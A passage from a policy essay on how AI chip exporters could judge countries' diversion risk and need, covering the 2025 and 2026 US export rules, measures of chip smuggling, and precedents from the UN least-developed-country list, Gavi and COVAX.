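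American companies complained too. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, argued in February 2025 that the caps would push friendly countries such as Switzerland, India and Israel towards Chinese suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, had complained in January that the government was rushing out a major change without meaningful advice from industry. In its later formal comments (2025), it accepted that export controls are an important tool for national security.

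Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS began to rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, ten times what the cap would have allowed over three years. BIS did not argue that it had misjudged the risk in any country, so the repeal did not settle whether its ratings were right.

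### Five countries in November 2026

A draft of March 2026 that linked large chip purchases to foreign investment in the United States was never adopted. The rule that finally replaced the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November. Besides controls on remote access, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Chips going to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

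In its summary of the rule, BIS describes the five as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but in the background section it calls the risk "unacceptable". "Higher-than-normal" is a comparison with other countries, while "unacceptable" is a judgement about how much risk the United States will tolerate. A country's risk could be well above normal and still be small.

BIS offers the same evidence for all five countries. It says it is responding to concerns that advanced computing equipment is being diverted without permission to entities and countries of concern, according to a Portuguese quotation in Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026). *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives no other reason. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*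 (2026), from the little-known news site Bureaucracy Times, reports that the rule contains no country-by-country account of the evidence.

BIS has said more about how it will treat licence applications. It will decide them case by case, considering the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement (National Law Review). The last two resemble the 2007 factors, and officials could assess them with evidence. But BIS considers them only once a country is on the list.

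The five also get a less favourable review than some countries that have been subject to licence requirements for longer. A&O Shearman reports a presumption of approval for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS lists over concerns about national security and missile technology. An application to ship chips to a local company in Kazakhstan therefore has a better initial chance of approval than one for Singapore. In 2022 BIS and the US Treasury put both countries on a public list of common transshipment points for goods bound for Russia, along with Brazil, the Emirates and Taiwan.

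The United Arab Emirates remains under separate export terms. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that preapproved buyers there still need no licence, and A&O Shearman reports a presumption of approval for other buyers.

The Secretary of Commerce may add any country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. This criterion at least depends on conduct that a government can change.

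Within the five countries, a company does not need a licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter files a monthly report on who received the chips, which model they were, how many there were and where they went. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, the economist Ramkishen Rajan points out that two companies in the same Singapore building could face quite different rules. Singtel, a Singaporean telecoms company whose AI platform mainly serves public agencies and researchers, needs a licence for new chips, while the American data centre company Digital Realty thinks it might gain an advantage.

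BIS inspects foreign buyers and keeps the records of those visits, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text of this rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The firm also doubts that BIS has the legal power to regulate remote access, because BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity is a service outside its regulations. The country list is on firmer legal ground because it concerns shipments of chips.

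### How the named governments replied

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. American authorities are investigating whether it helped divert chips to China, which it denies. On 8 November 2026 the press disclosed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia's chief executive resigned on 12 November, and BIS released the rule on 16 November. BIS does not cite Megaspeed as a cause in the rule.

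Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check companies in Singapore and said his government knew exactly how operators there deployed advanced chips (The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). In February 2025, Singapore had begun investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, and that June it let BIS inspect Megaspeed's goods and documents. It says it then received little help from American authorities, or from Supermicro, the American server maker it believes was involved in the transactions. Two days after the US announcement, Singapore's digital ministry said that its minister and the head of BIS had acknowledged a "strong track record of cooperation" (CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). If BIS agrees, Singapore should do well on one of the review factors, which would make its place on the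 list harder to explain.

Malaysia promised to comply with the American rules. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to follow them, but said he had seen no documents showing that their tenants had traded or re-exported chips. "We cannot simply accuse," he said in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. He said Malaysia was checking customs records and wanted to know who had re-exported chips, when and how many.

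Malaysia had already tried to reduce the risk. On 14 July 2025 its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (2025) began to require permits for advanced American AI chips leaving the country. A month later a former BIS official suggested that this might persuade Washington to exempt Malaysia from coming restrictions (Export Compliance Daily, *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs*, 2025). Washington included Malaysia in them anyway. BIS may have good reason to think that the permits did not work, but without an explanation, other governments will learn that requiring such permits gains them nothing.

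Malaysia's controls have gaps. The country does not require data centres to say who their end users are, and people in the industry estimate that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. In late November, the trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China. It now plans to make data centres disclose how many controlled chips they import.

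But renting chips to Chinese customers is different from diverting chips. The hardware stays where the exporter sent it, and American law generally did not forbid the rental until November 2026. If officials put Malaysia on the list because of its Chinese customers, they counted the same concern twice, since the new licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies already applies worldwide.

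Brazilian officials told the press that they had not ruled out negotiating or challenging the rule, but that it had caused no great alarm in the government (Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*). In Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil*, Igor Lucena, an economist at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, suggested that Washington had another motive: to show its displeasure at Brazil's regulation of large technology companies and at President Lula's criticism. He offers no proof, but BIS has not published any evidence about Brazil, so Brazilians have little to refute him with.

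### How many chips go missing

A supplier rating countries on evidence would first need to decide what to count. Suppose Osterra imports 100,000 chips a year and smugglers take 200 of them, while Valdune imports 1,000 and smugglers take 100. Osterra sends twice as many chips to barred buyers, but a chip sent to Valdune is 50 times as likely to be diverted. A government trying to limit China's total computing power should worry more about Osterra, while one deciding whether to approve a particular shipment should worry more about Valdune. "Higher-than-normal risk" could refer to either the number of chips diverted or the share.

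Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. In 2025 researchers at CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with 140,000 as their central figure. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls in spring 2025. At the $34,000 that a flagship chip cost in 2022, that would be about 29,000 chips, or nearly 120,000 over a year. Smugglers charge more than the list price, so the true number was probably lower. The two estimates are roughly consistent, but neither shows what share went through Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, which officials would need to know to rate those countries. Because the total could be off by a factor of ten or more, they could not reliably rank countries by dividing it among them.

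Prosecutions are better documented, but a country that investigates diligently will have more of them than one that does not. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million that went on to Malaysia. That December, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Warehouse workers in the United States had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. If officials rated countries by published prosecutions, the United States would rank among the riskiest destinations for chips, and Singapore would be rated riskier for having charged the three men.

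Officials can in principle use customs data to find leaks that nobody has investigated. They take the number of chips that entered a country and subtract those that operators can show, those that left legally and those that broke. Suppose Valdune's records show 20,000 chips coming in. Inspectors find 17,400 in data centres, exporters hold permits for 2,000 that left, and operators scrapped 300. That leaves 300 missing, or 1.5% of imports. If the import figure is wrong by 3% in either direction, the number missing could be anywhere from none to 900. Real customs data may well be less accurate, because the international customs codes do not separate a server full of AI chips from an ordinary one.

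Inspections avoid this problem if the inspectors start from a list of serial numbers supplied by the manufacturer. But according to the CNAS researchers, BIS had only one export-control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia. Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two others with sending servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. The prosecutors allege that the group set up thousands of dummy servers to mislead people who came to check. The inspection rule imagined earlier for Osterra and Valdune would therefore need to require inspectors to switch on the machines and read the serial numbers from the chips themselves.

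A simpler measure is whether a government lets inspectors in. Since October 2022, BIS policy has been to start putting a buyer on a public warning list if a foreign government prevents a check on it for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS can move to blacklist the buyer. These listings apply to companies, but a supplier could easily publish the number of refused and delayed visits for each country.

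### Scoring a country's export controls

Another approach is to rate each country's system for preventing diversion. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, has done this since 2017 in its Peddling Peril Index, which ranks about 200 countries and territories. It scores them on international commitments, legislation, the ability to monitor and detect trade in sensitive goods, the ability to stop the financing of weapons programmes, and enforcement, with the most weight on the last two.

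A supplier that based its threshold on this index would find it harder to favour friendly countries. The EU is similarly constrained when it relies on the World Bank's income classes. A country near the threshold could also see which category had lowered its score and improve it by passing a law or training its customs officers.

The index has weaknesses as a guide to AI chips. It was designed around goods for nuclear and other weapons programmes. Malaysia has had a general law on strategic trade since 2010, but until the directive of July 2025 companies could send American AI chips out of the country without a permit specifically for them. A country can therefore score well on legislation and still lack controls on the goods that worry the supplier. A country with strong controls can also have many chips diverted if a great deal of trade passes through it. A poor country with weak customs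 may score badly even if nobody has ever smuggled a chip through it.

A sensible rating would probably combine the quality of a country's controls with the results of inspections there, and use trade data only to decide where to inspect first. A country with few chips and no history of losses could start with a modest allowance and earn a larger one, so a low index score would not shut it out.

### Singapore's 22% and 1%

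Singapore shows how much a country's rating can depend on the choice of data. When Nvidia attributed revenue to the place where it sent the bill, Singapore accounted for about 22% of its revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2024, and 18%, or about $23.7 billion, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia explained in its annual report that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and almost always had the products shipped elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue.

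The Singaporean government puts the figure at about 1%, and people use that number in two ways. In February 2025 a minister said that Nvidia's deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's total revenue, which would mean that at most about one dollar in 22 billed to Singapore paid for equipment that stayed there. When Wong defended his country in November 2026, The Straits Times reported that only 1% of the chips were used in Singapore. If that means 1% of the chips billed there, it would be about 0.2% of Nvidia's sales. Either way, at least 95% of the business billed to Singapore ended up elsewhere.

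More than $20 billion worth of Nvidia's products a year was invoiced in Singapore but delivered elsewhere. A multinational might legally pay for servers in Ohio or Malaysia through a Singaporean subsidiary, for tax or administrative reasons. The servers in the Singapore fraud case, worth $390 million, would amount to less than 2% of that trade. But a long chain of invoices makes it easier to hide a false buyer, so investigators have good reason to look more closely at such sales.

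The November rule hardly affects most of them. BIS bases the licence requirement on where the chips are going, so a server billed to Singapore needs a licence if it is delivered to Malaysia, which is on the list, but generally not if it is delivered to India. Wong expected some effect on transshipment and thought Singapore could manage it. He was more concerned about the chips that Singaporean companies use at home. His government says it tracks where those chips are, so the licence requirement falls mainly on what is probably the least risky part of Singapore's trade. A better response to the 22% would be to make exporters report the payer, recipient and final location for every large sale, as they must now do each month for American-owned buyers in the five countries.

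### The two rules and the six questions

Both rules do badly on the six questions set out earlier for judging a difference between countries, though for partly different reasons.

| Question | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What is the difference for? | Preventing diversion, but also spreading AI among close partners | Preventing diversion, mainly to China |
| Is the criterion linked to it? | Anti-diversion measures are; economic promise is not | The factors for reviewing licences are; the basis for the list is unclear |
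| Can every country that qualifies get the same treatment? | No for the list of 18; largely yes for companies seeking verified status | No: the Emirates have terms of their own |
| Can others check the evidence? | No scores for any country | One general reason for all five |
| Same facts, same result? | Doubtful within the EU | Doubtful for Singapore and the Emirates |
| A way in and out? | A government could double its cap by agreement | Individual licences, but no stated test for leaving the list |

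Two of the reasons BIS gave for upgrading the Emirates concern diversion, namely its working trade controls and its resident American officer. Singapore has both, with a law on strategic goods in place since 2003 and BIS's officer for South-East Asia based there. BIS may know of another difference between the two countries. For example, it may have better records of where the Emirates' chips are, because only approved recipients there get the easiest terms. But BIS could offer approved companies in Singapore the same terms.

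A respectable defence of the Diffusion Rule is that officials cannot measure diversion well, and a cap limits the loss without requiring an accurate rating. If a country may import 50,000 chips and officials cannot tell whether 1% or 10% will leak, the loss will still be between 500 and 5,000. The November rule sets no cap for the five countries, so limiting the loss depends on officials judging each application correctly. The Diffusion Rule's verified-user routes also let a company in a low-rated country qualify on its own security, whatever BIS thought of its government. This was fairer to a company in India or Poland than a simple refusal.

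This argument supports having caps, but not the choice of which countries to exempt. If officials cannot measure diversion, they have little basis for concluding that Spain needs no limit and Portugal needs one. They could have applied the same cap to all countries and raised it for those that passed inspection. That policy would have been easier to defend, though it would have been much harder to persuade Japan or Germany to accept it.

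Supporters of the November rule can argue that smugglers adapt faster than evidence accumulates. On 23 November BIS blacklisted seven companies because of the risk that they would divert chips. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* lists three in Singapore, one in Thailand and three that BIS described as Malaysian. Malaysia says that only two of those three are Malaysian. The other is probably PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" marks an Indonesian company. Four of the five countries therefore appear to have had at least one suspect company, and several of the seven companies have Megaspeed in their names. If BIS blacklists one company, its owners can register another in a neighbouring country. A licence requirement for the whole region allows officials to examine the new company before it receives any chips. It is also much milder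 than a ban, and may delay an honest buyer by only a few weeks.

Exempting American companies has a similar rationale. If the Singaporean subsidiary of an American company resells chips, American prosecutors can go after the parent, its assets and its managers. They have much less power over a Singaporean owner who leaves for China. But the guilty Texas company shows that an American headquarters does not guarantee compliance. BIS could have served the same purpose by offering the exemption to any company that accepted American audits and put up a large bond, and Singtel could qualify.

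None of this explains the treatment of Brazil, which is far from the other countries and has no company among the seven. Brazil belongs to the international export-control regimes for nuclear and missile goods, so BIS's country groups credit it with cooperation in those fields. The U.S. government may have evidence of a smuggling route through Brazil, or it may have wanted to close a route before anyone used it. Brazil could prosecute smugglers in the first case but could only offer assurances in the second.

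### Evidence that officials cannot publish

Officials may well know more about the five countries than they can reveal, because they need to protect informants or save evidence for a trial. Singapore's government had asked for American help and received little, but its digital minister, Josephine Teo, conceded that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information (CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*).

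BIS could still publish each country's results without revealing its sources. It could report, for example, that Malaysia had failed on the effectiveness of its controls but passed on cooperation. It could also say whether it had confirmed diversion, suspected it or feared it might happen in future. If BIS had no confirmed case in Brazil, it could say so without exposing an informant, although the disclosure might embarrass the officials who chose Brazil.

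A government can also share more in private than in public. Johari asked for shipping manifests. If American officials gave him the serial numbers of chips that had turned up in China, Malaysian customs could trace who had imported them, and the Americans would not need to explain how they had found them. The risk is that some official in the recipient country may be helping the smugglers, so Washington could start with a few old cases and see whether Malaysia acted on them.

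An independent judge or inspector with a security clearance, from the supplying country, could read the most sensitive material and report publicly on whether it supported the listing. This reviewer would share many of the government's assumptions and might defer to it too readily, so foreign governments would have reason to want more than this. But the reviewer could at least confirm whether a secret file on Brazil existed.

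## Giving more to countries in greater need

There are too few chips to fill every order, so a supplier has to choose even among the countries it trusts not to lose them. It could first serve whoever pays most, whoever orders first, or the countries in greatest need. In the EU tariff case, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted treating countries differently according to need, as long as the need is assessed by an objective standard.

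International organisations have had to turn need into numbers before, for tariffs, aid and vaccines. AI has no accepted equivalent yet.

### The UN's test for least developed countries

The United Nations has kept a list of least developed countries since 1971. Countries on it can sell to many markets duty-free and get easier terms for aid. A group of independent experts, the Committee for Development Policy, reviews the list every three years using three criteria, which UN DESA's *2024 Country Snapshots* (2024) sets out. (DESA is the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.)

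The first is gross national income (GNI) per person, which is what a country's residents earn at home and abroad divided by its population. The human assets index combines six indicators of health and education, such as child mortality and adult literacy, and a higher score is better. The economic and environmental vulnerability index combines eight indicators, such as dependence on a few exports, and a higher score means greater vulnerability. Each indicator has equal weight within its index, according to the UN Committee for Development Policy (2023).

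| Criterion (2024 review) | To join the list | To leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $1,088 or below | $1,306 or above |
| Human assets index | 60 or below | 66 or above |
| Vulnerability index | 36 or above | 32 or below |

The United Nations' *Identification of Eligible Countries* explains that a country must meet all three entry thresholds to join the least developed country category. To leave, it must pass two of the three exit thresholds at two reviews in a row, unless its income is far enough above the income threshold to qualify by itself.

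The gap between the entry and exit levels stops a country whose income hovers around $1,100 from joining and leaving every few years. It also means that two countries with identical scores can get different treatment. A country with an income of $1,200, a human assets score of 63 and a vulnerability score of 34 stays on the list if it is already there, but cannot join if it isn't. The added stability seems to justify breaking the rule that the same facts should give the same result.

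Bangladesh passes the exit test easily. At the 2024 review, its income per person was $2,684, its human assets score 77.5 and its vulnerability score 21.9, according to Ajker Patrika's *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment*. It had also met all three thresholds in 2018 and 2021.

Bangladesh is still on the UN's list of least developed countries. The UN first postponed its exit from 2024 to 2026 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. In October 2026 the General Assembly postponed it again, to November 2029, and gave Nepal the same extension. Bangladesh's government had cited wars abroad, trouble in its financial sector and the political transition after the 2024 uprising, according to Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation postponed by 3 years to November 2029*. The UN committee noted that a domestic political transition is not grounds for more time under its rules, but thought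 this one merited consideration. No country opposed the extension.

Bangladesh made the request because about 73% of its exports benefit from preferences for least developed countries, and without them its exporters would face an average tariff of 12.5%. Leaving the list would not itself make Bangladesh richer, but its customers would pay more. Donors can make this change less abrupt. The EU and the United Kingdom each continue the old treatment for three years after a country leaves, which could keep Bangladesh's exports to the EU duty-free into 2032 (Textalks' *UN Extends Bangladesh’s LDC Graduation to 2029* (2026)).

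The scores are objective, but governments decide when they take effect. A chip supplier that copied the test would need to set in advance how many extensions a country could have and on what grounds, or every country about to stop qualifying would ask for one.

### Gavi's income limit

Gavi, an alliance of governments, UN agencies, foundations and vaccine makers, helps poor countries pay for vaccines. It decides eligibility by income alone. In 2026 a country qualifies if its latest gross national income per person is $2,300 or less, and Gavi lists 56 eligible countries. The World Bank calculates the incomes, so Gavi sets only the limit.

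For example, Angola, an oil exporter, had an income per person of $5,300 in 2014 and stopped qualifying for Gavi's support in 2018. Its income then fell to $1,770 in 2021 before recovering to $2,130 in 2023. Gavi used a three-year average to group countries for 2025, and Angola's average of $1,933 was a little above the income limit for support, which was just over $1,800. As an exception, Gavi raised the limit for 2026, saying it wanted to reduce the risk of countries failing after they lost support. Angola and Timor-Leste became eligible again.

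Angola was therefore poorer in 2021, when it did not qualify, than in 2023, the last year before Gavi's new reference year. Averaging protects a country from losing support after one good year. Because the latest income also counts, a country that suddenly becomes poor does not have to wait for its average to fall. But a country's recorded income can jump without anyone earning more. When Ghana's statisticians updated their methods in 2010, they raised their estimate of the economy's size by about 60%.

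Gavi ends support less abruptly than the UN does. A country begins to lose support only when its latest income and its three-year average are both above the limit and it pays for at least 35% of the vaccine doses it needs. Support then shrinks over eight years, during which the country can still apply for new vaccines. Bangladesh is in this phase.

In 2022, nine of the 19 countries that had left Gavi's support lacked the human papillomavirus vaccine in their routine programmes, and eight lacked the rotavirus vaccine, according to a board document seen by Devex. Among lower-middle-income countries that had never qualified for support, 71% were missing key vaccines or had them only in private clinics. A country slightly above an income limit can need help nearly as much as one slightly below it, so a supplier using such a limit should reduce its help gradually on both sides.

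### Vaccines by population, then by risk and need

In 2020 Gavi, the World Health Organization (WHO) and a research fund set up COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines and share them among countries. Each participating country would get doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20% of its people, roughly the share who were health workers, elderly or otherwise at high risk. After that, COVAX would consider how threatened and how vulnerable each country was.

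Population is easy to check, but allocating doses by population didn't account for the doses countries already had. In June 2021 COVAX sent Britain about 530,000 doses, more than twice what it sent to all of Africa that month, although Britain had already vaccinated most of its adults with doses it had bought itself. That October, COVAX began directing doses to the countries with the lowest vaccination rates.

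A better formula would not have saved COVAX, because its rule applied only to the doses it could get. Rich governments had signed contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had much money, and the manufacturers served them first. In spring 2021 India, facing a huge outbreak, largely stopped exports from the factory that COVAX relied on most. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half of them. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

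Governments tried to fix this in the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts before a pandemic, giving the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production as they made it. They would donate at least 10% of production and sell the rest of the reserved share at affordable prices. The reserved share would be distributed "on the basis of public health risk and need", with particular attention to developing countries ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

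Under the agreement, a country at greater risk from a virus has a stronger claim to vaccines, whereas in export control a greater risk of diversion weakens a country's claim to chips. The agreement gives no formula for risk or need, so the WHO would have to devise one, probably in a hurry.

None of this is in force. Manufacturers' obligations depend on an unfinished annex on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them. According to PAHO (2025), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, governments cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect. In May 2026 the Assembly gave the negotiators another year. A ninth round ended in November with "significant progress" but no text, and three more will follow from January to March (Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les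 pandémies* (2026)). The target for finishing the annex is May 2027 (the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

The African countries and the EU disagree about where laboratories should keep pathogen data, on what terms they may share it, and when the duty to share benefits begins. Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that negotiators are also divided over whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum requirements. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026.

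Poor countries can bargain for vaccines because vaccine makers need samples of new viruses, which those countries often have. A poor country has less to offer a chip company, although its government could help to stop smuggling, and its minerals or electricity might matter in some cases.

### What would count as needing AI?

Low income is different from a need for AI, and several other measures of need are available. These would give priority to very different countries, and each would point to a different kind of help.

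| Measure | Who would come first | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | Burundi or another of the poorest countries | Money, or free use of models |
| AI computing power per person | Well over 100 countries tied near zero | Chips or rented computing power |
| Share of adults who use AI | Mostly poor countries in Africa and Asia | Depends on why few people use it |
| AI readiness, lowest first | Poor countries with weak institutions | Electricity, internet access, training |
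| Languages that models handle badly | Countries such as Malawi and Laos | Text and speech data, better models |
| Exposure to cyberattack | Highly digital countries, or those with weak defences | Tools for finding and fixing flaws |

As a measure of need for chips, computing power per person can't rank the countries that have no computing power, so a tiny rich state without a data centre would tie with Malawi. The measure also doesn't show who uses the machines. Malaysia looks well supplied by this measure, but much of its data-centre capacity serves Chinese customers.

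The most detailed figures on adoption come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of working-age people who use AI tools from anonymised data on its own products, then adjusts for access to devices and for mobile use (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). By June 2026 the share was 28.8% in the richer countries Microsoft groups as the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The gap had widened by half a percentage point in three months, although the ratio between the two shares stayed at about 1.8.

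Adoption gives some odd results as a measure of need. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) reports that 31.3% of working-age Americans used AI in early 2026, compared with 70.1% in the Emirates. A supplier that relied on adoption alone would treat the United States as needier than the Emirates, even though the United States has received most of the world's AI computing power. People may also use AI little because they can't afford it, can't get online or don't want it, and chips would not solve those problems.

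The data are also weakest where Microsoft has few customers. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft plans to widen the measure in its next report, which should raise China's rate in particular (ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*). China would then appear less needy even if its use of AI had not changed. Microsoft also sells AI to the countries it ranks, so a supplier would do better to have an outside body collect the figures.

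Readiness indices score countries on factors such as digital infrastructure, skills and regulation. The International Monetary Fund published one in 2024 that covered 174 economies and ranked Singapore first. It is unclear which countries a supplier should prioritize based on such an index. Countries at the bottom need the most help, but chips sent there first might sit idle for lack of power or engineers. Countries in the middle could use the chips sooner, but that is an argument based on efficiency rather than need.

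Language is a more promising measure because it identifies a need that AI suppliers can meet. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower adoption in countries where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Microsoft also credits better handling of Asian languages with part of the recent growth in adoption in Asia. Testers could ask a model the same questions in many languages and compare the answers. The remedy would be better training data. Sending chips to Malawi, for example, would do little unless somebody used them to train a model in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language.

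Measuring need by exposure to cyberattack would favour yet another group of countries. A count of attacks would probably put large, rich and heavily digital countries near the front. A supplier that also considered how much harm an attack would do might choose a smaller country, such as Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its government's computers. Developers face this choice when a new model is good at finding security flaws, as Anthropic did when it selected which cyberdefenders would get early access to such a model.

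No single measure of need would suit every kind of AI. The Appellate Body's requirement of a sufficient connection between a preference and the need it is meant to relieve is useful here. A supplier should use language scores to decide where to improve its models, and computing power per person to decide who gets rented computing time. It should not combine the six measures into one index, because the choice of weights could put almost any poor country first.

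### Three ways to share the benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a paper for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides the possible help into resources, access and money. Each form of help has different security risks.

Sharing resources means giving countries what developers use to build AI, including computing power, data, skilled people and information about training methods. This would most help a country that wants to build its own models. It is also the most dangerous route, because the same resources could help someone prepare cyberattacks or biological weapons. GovAI's researchers also worry that more developers competing at the frontier would lead to less safety testing. The danger depends partly on the form the resources take. A donor can cut off cloud computing time more easily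 than it can recover chips, and the cloud company can check whether customers are training a high-risk model.

Sharing access means helping people use finished systems, through subsidies, lower prices or free models. A developer that offers a model online can block harmful requests and suspend accounts, but nobody can recall published weights. The report suggests starting with narrow applications for health, farming or education, which have fewer dangerous uses than a general model.

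Sharing money could mean larger aid budgets, a global fund or direct payments to individuals. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Sharing money does not in itself spread dangerous capabilities, although a government could spend it on chips. The obstacles are mainly political and legal. Only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, and company directors may owe shareholders the profits they would be giving away.

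Dennis and colleagues favour building internet connections and other basic infrastructure straight away, which is hard to fault. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, so most could not have used even a free chatbot. Better connections would also be useful whatever happened to AI. They recognise that market forces may spread much of the rest without help, since prices are falling and people in most countries can download capable models.

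The researchers leave open whether each country or each person should get an equal share. Suppose a donor divided 100,000 chips among the 44 least developed countries that UN DESA (2025) listed. If each country got the same number, Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would get 2,273 chips, as would Ethiopia, which has more than 130 million. If the chips were divided by population, Ethiopia would get about 11,000 and Tuvalu one at most.

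### When the neediest country is also the riskiest

Countries in greater need often also pose a higher diversion risk. Poor governments have less money for customs officers, inspectors and courts, so they tend to score badly on export controls.

Suppose a third invented country, Merrow, scores 90 out of 100 for need and 70 for diversion risk. Osterra and Valdune each score 10 for risk, but Osterra scores 20 for need and Valdune 50. Their supplier has some subsidised chips to give away and wants to take both scores into account.

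The supplier could exclude any country with a risk score above 50. Valdune would come first, Osterra second, and Merrow would get nothing. This rule is clear and protects the supplier, but need stops mattering once a country's score passes 50, so Merrow would be excluded even if it had the world's sickest population. A small error in customs data could also raise a country's score to 51 and leave it with nothing.

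The supplier could instead subtract some fraction of the risk score from the need score. The order then depends on the fraction.

| Country | Need | Risk | Need minus risk | Need minus half of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osterra | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Valdune | 50 | 10 | 40 | 45 |
| Merrow | 90 | 70 | 20 | 55 |

Valdune comes first if risk counts for more than two thirds as much as need, and Merrow comes first if it counts for less. No fact about either country determines the right weight, so the supplier would have to decide how much benefit in Merrow justifies one more smuggled chip. It could at least publish the weight before it saw the scores, so that nobody could adjust it to favor a friendly country.

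A worse flaw is that weighting lets great need offset even extreme risk. If risk counted for half the score, a country that scored 100 for both need and risk would get 50 points and rank above Valdune, even if that country's officials were certain to sell every chip. A supplier using weights would therefore still need a veto for the most extreme cases.

The third possibility is to give Merrow help in a form that is harder to divert. The supplier could pay for Merrow's hospitals and universities to rent computing power in a data centre in Valdune and use models online. Nobody in Merrow could smuggle the hardware, and the operator could close an account if a barred company was using it. The supplier would choose the form of help according to risk and the amount according to need, so Merrow could get the largest share of subsidised computing time while getting few or no chips.

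This seems the best of the three, because it ties each score to the problem it measures. But Merrow's hospitals would need reliable internet connections and might have to send patients' records abroad, and its government would depend on a supplier that could switch the service off. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use that threat to force a dependent country to adopt policies it doesn't want. The supplier could reduce the danger by signing a multi-year contract that listed the grounds for cutting Merrow off, and by letting an outside arbitrator review any suspension. It would still need the power to suspend a suspicious account immediately.

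The supplier could also send a small batch of chips as a test. If it sent 1,000 and smugglers took them all, the loss would be less than 1% of CNAS's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024. For a country with no AI data centre, 1,000 chips would be a substantial start. Inspectors could check the serial numbers after a year, and if the chips were still there, Merrow would have its own evidence to cite against a poor risk score.

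## Price, investment and other conditions attached to access

Merrow can buy 1,000 chips only if it accepts inspectors who would look for them after a year, while Osterra might get the same chips without inspections. Two countries can therefore have the same access to chips under different conditions.

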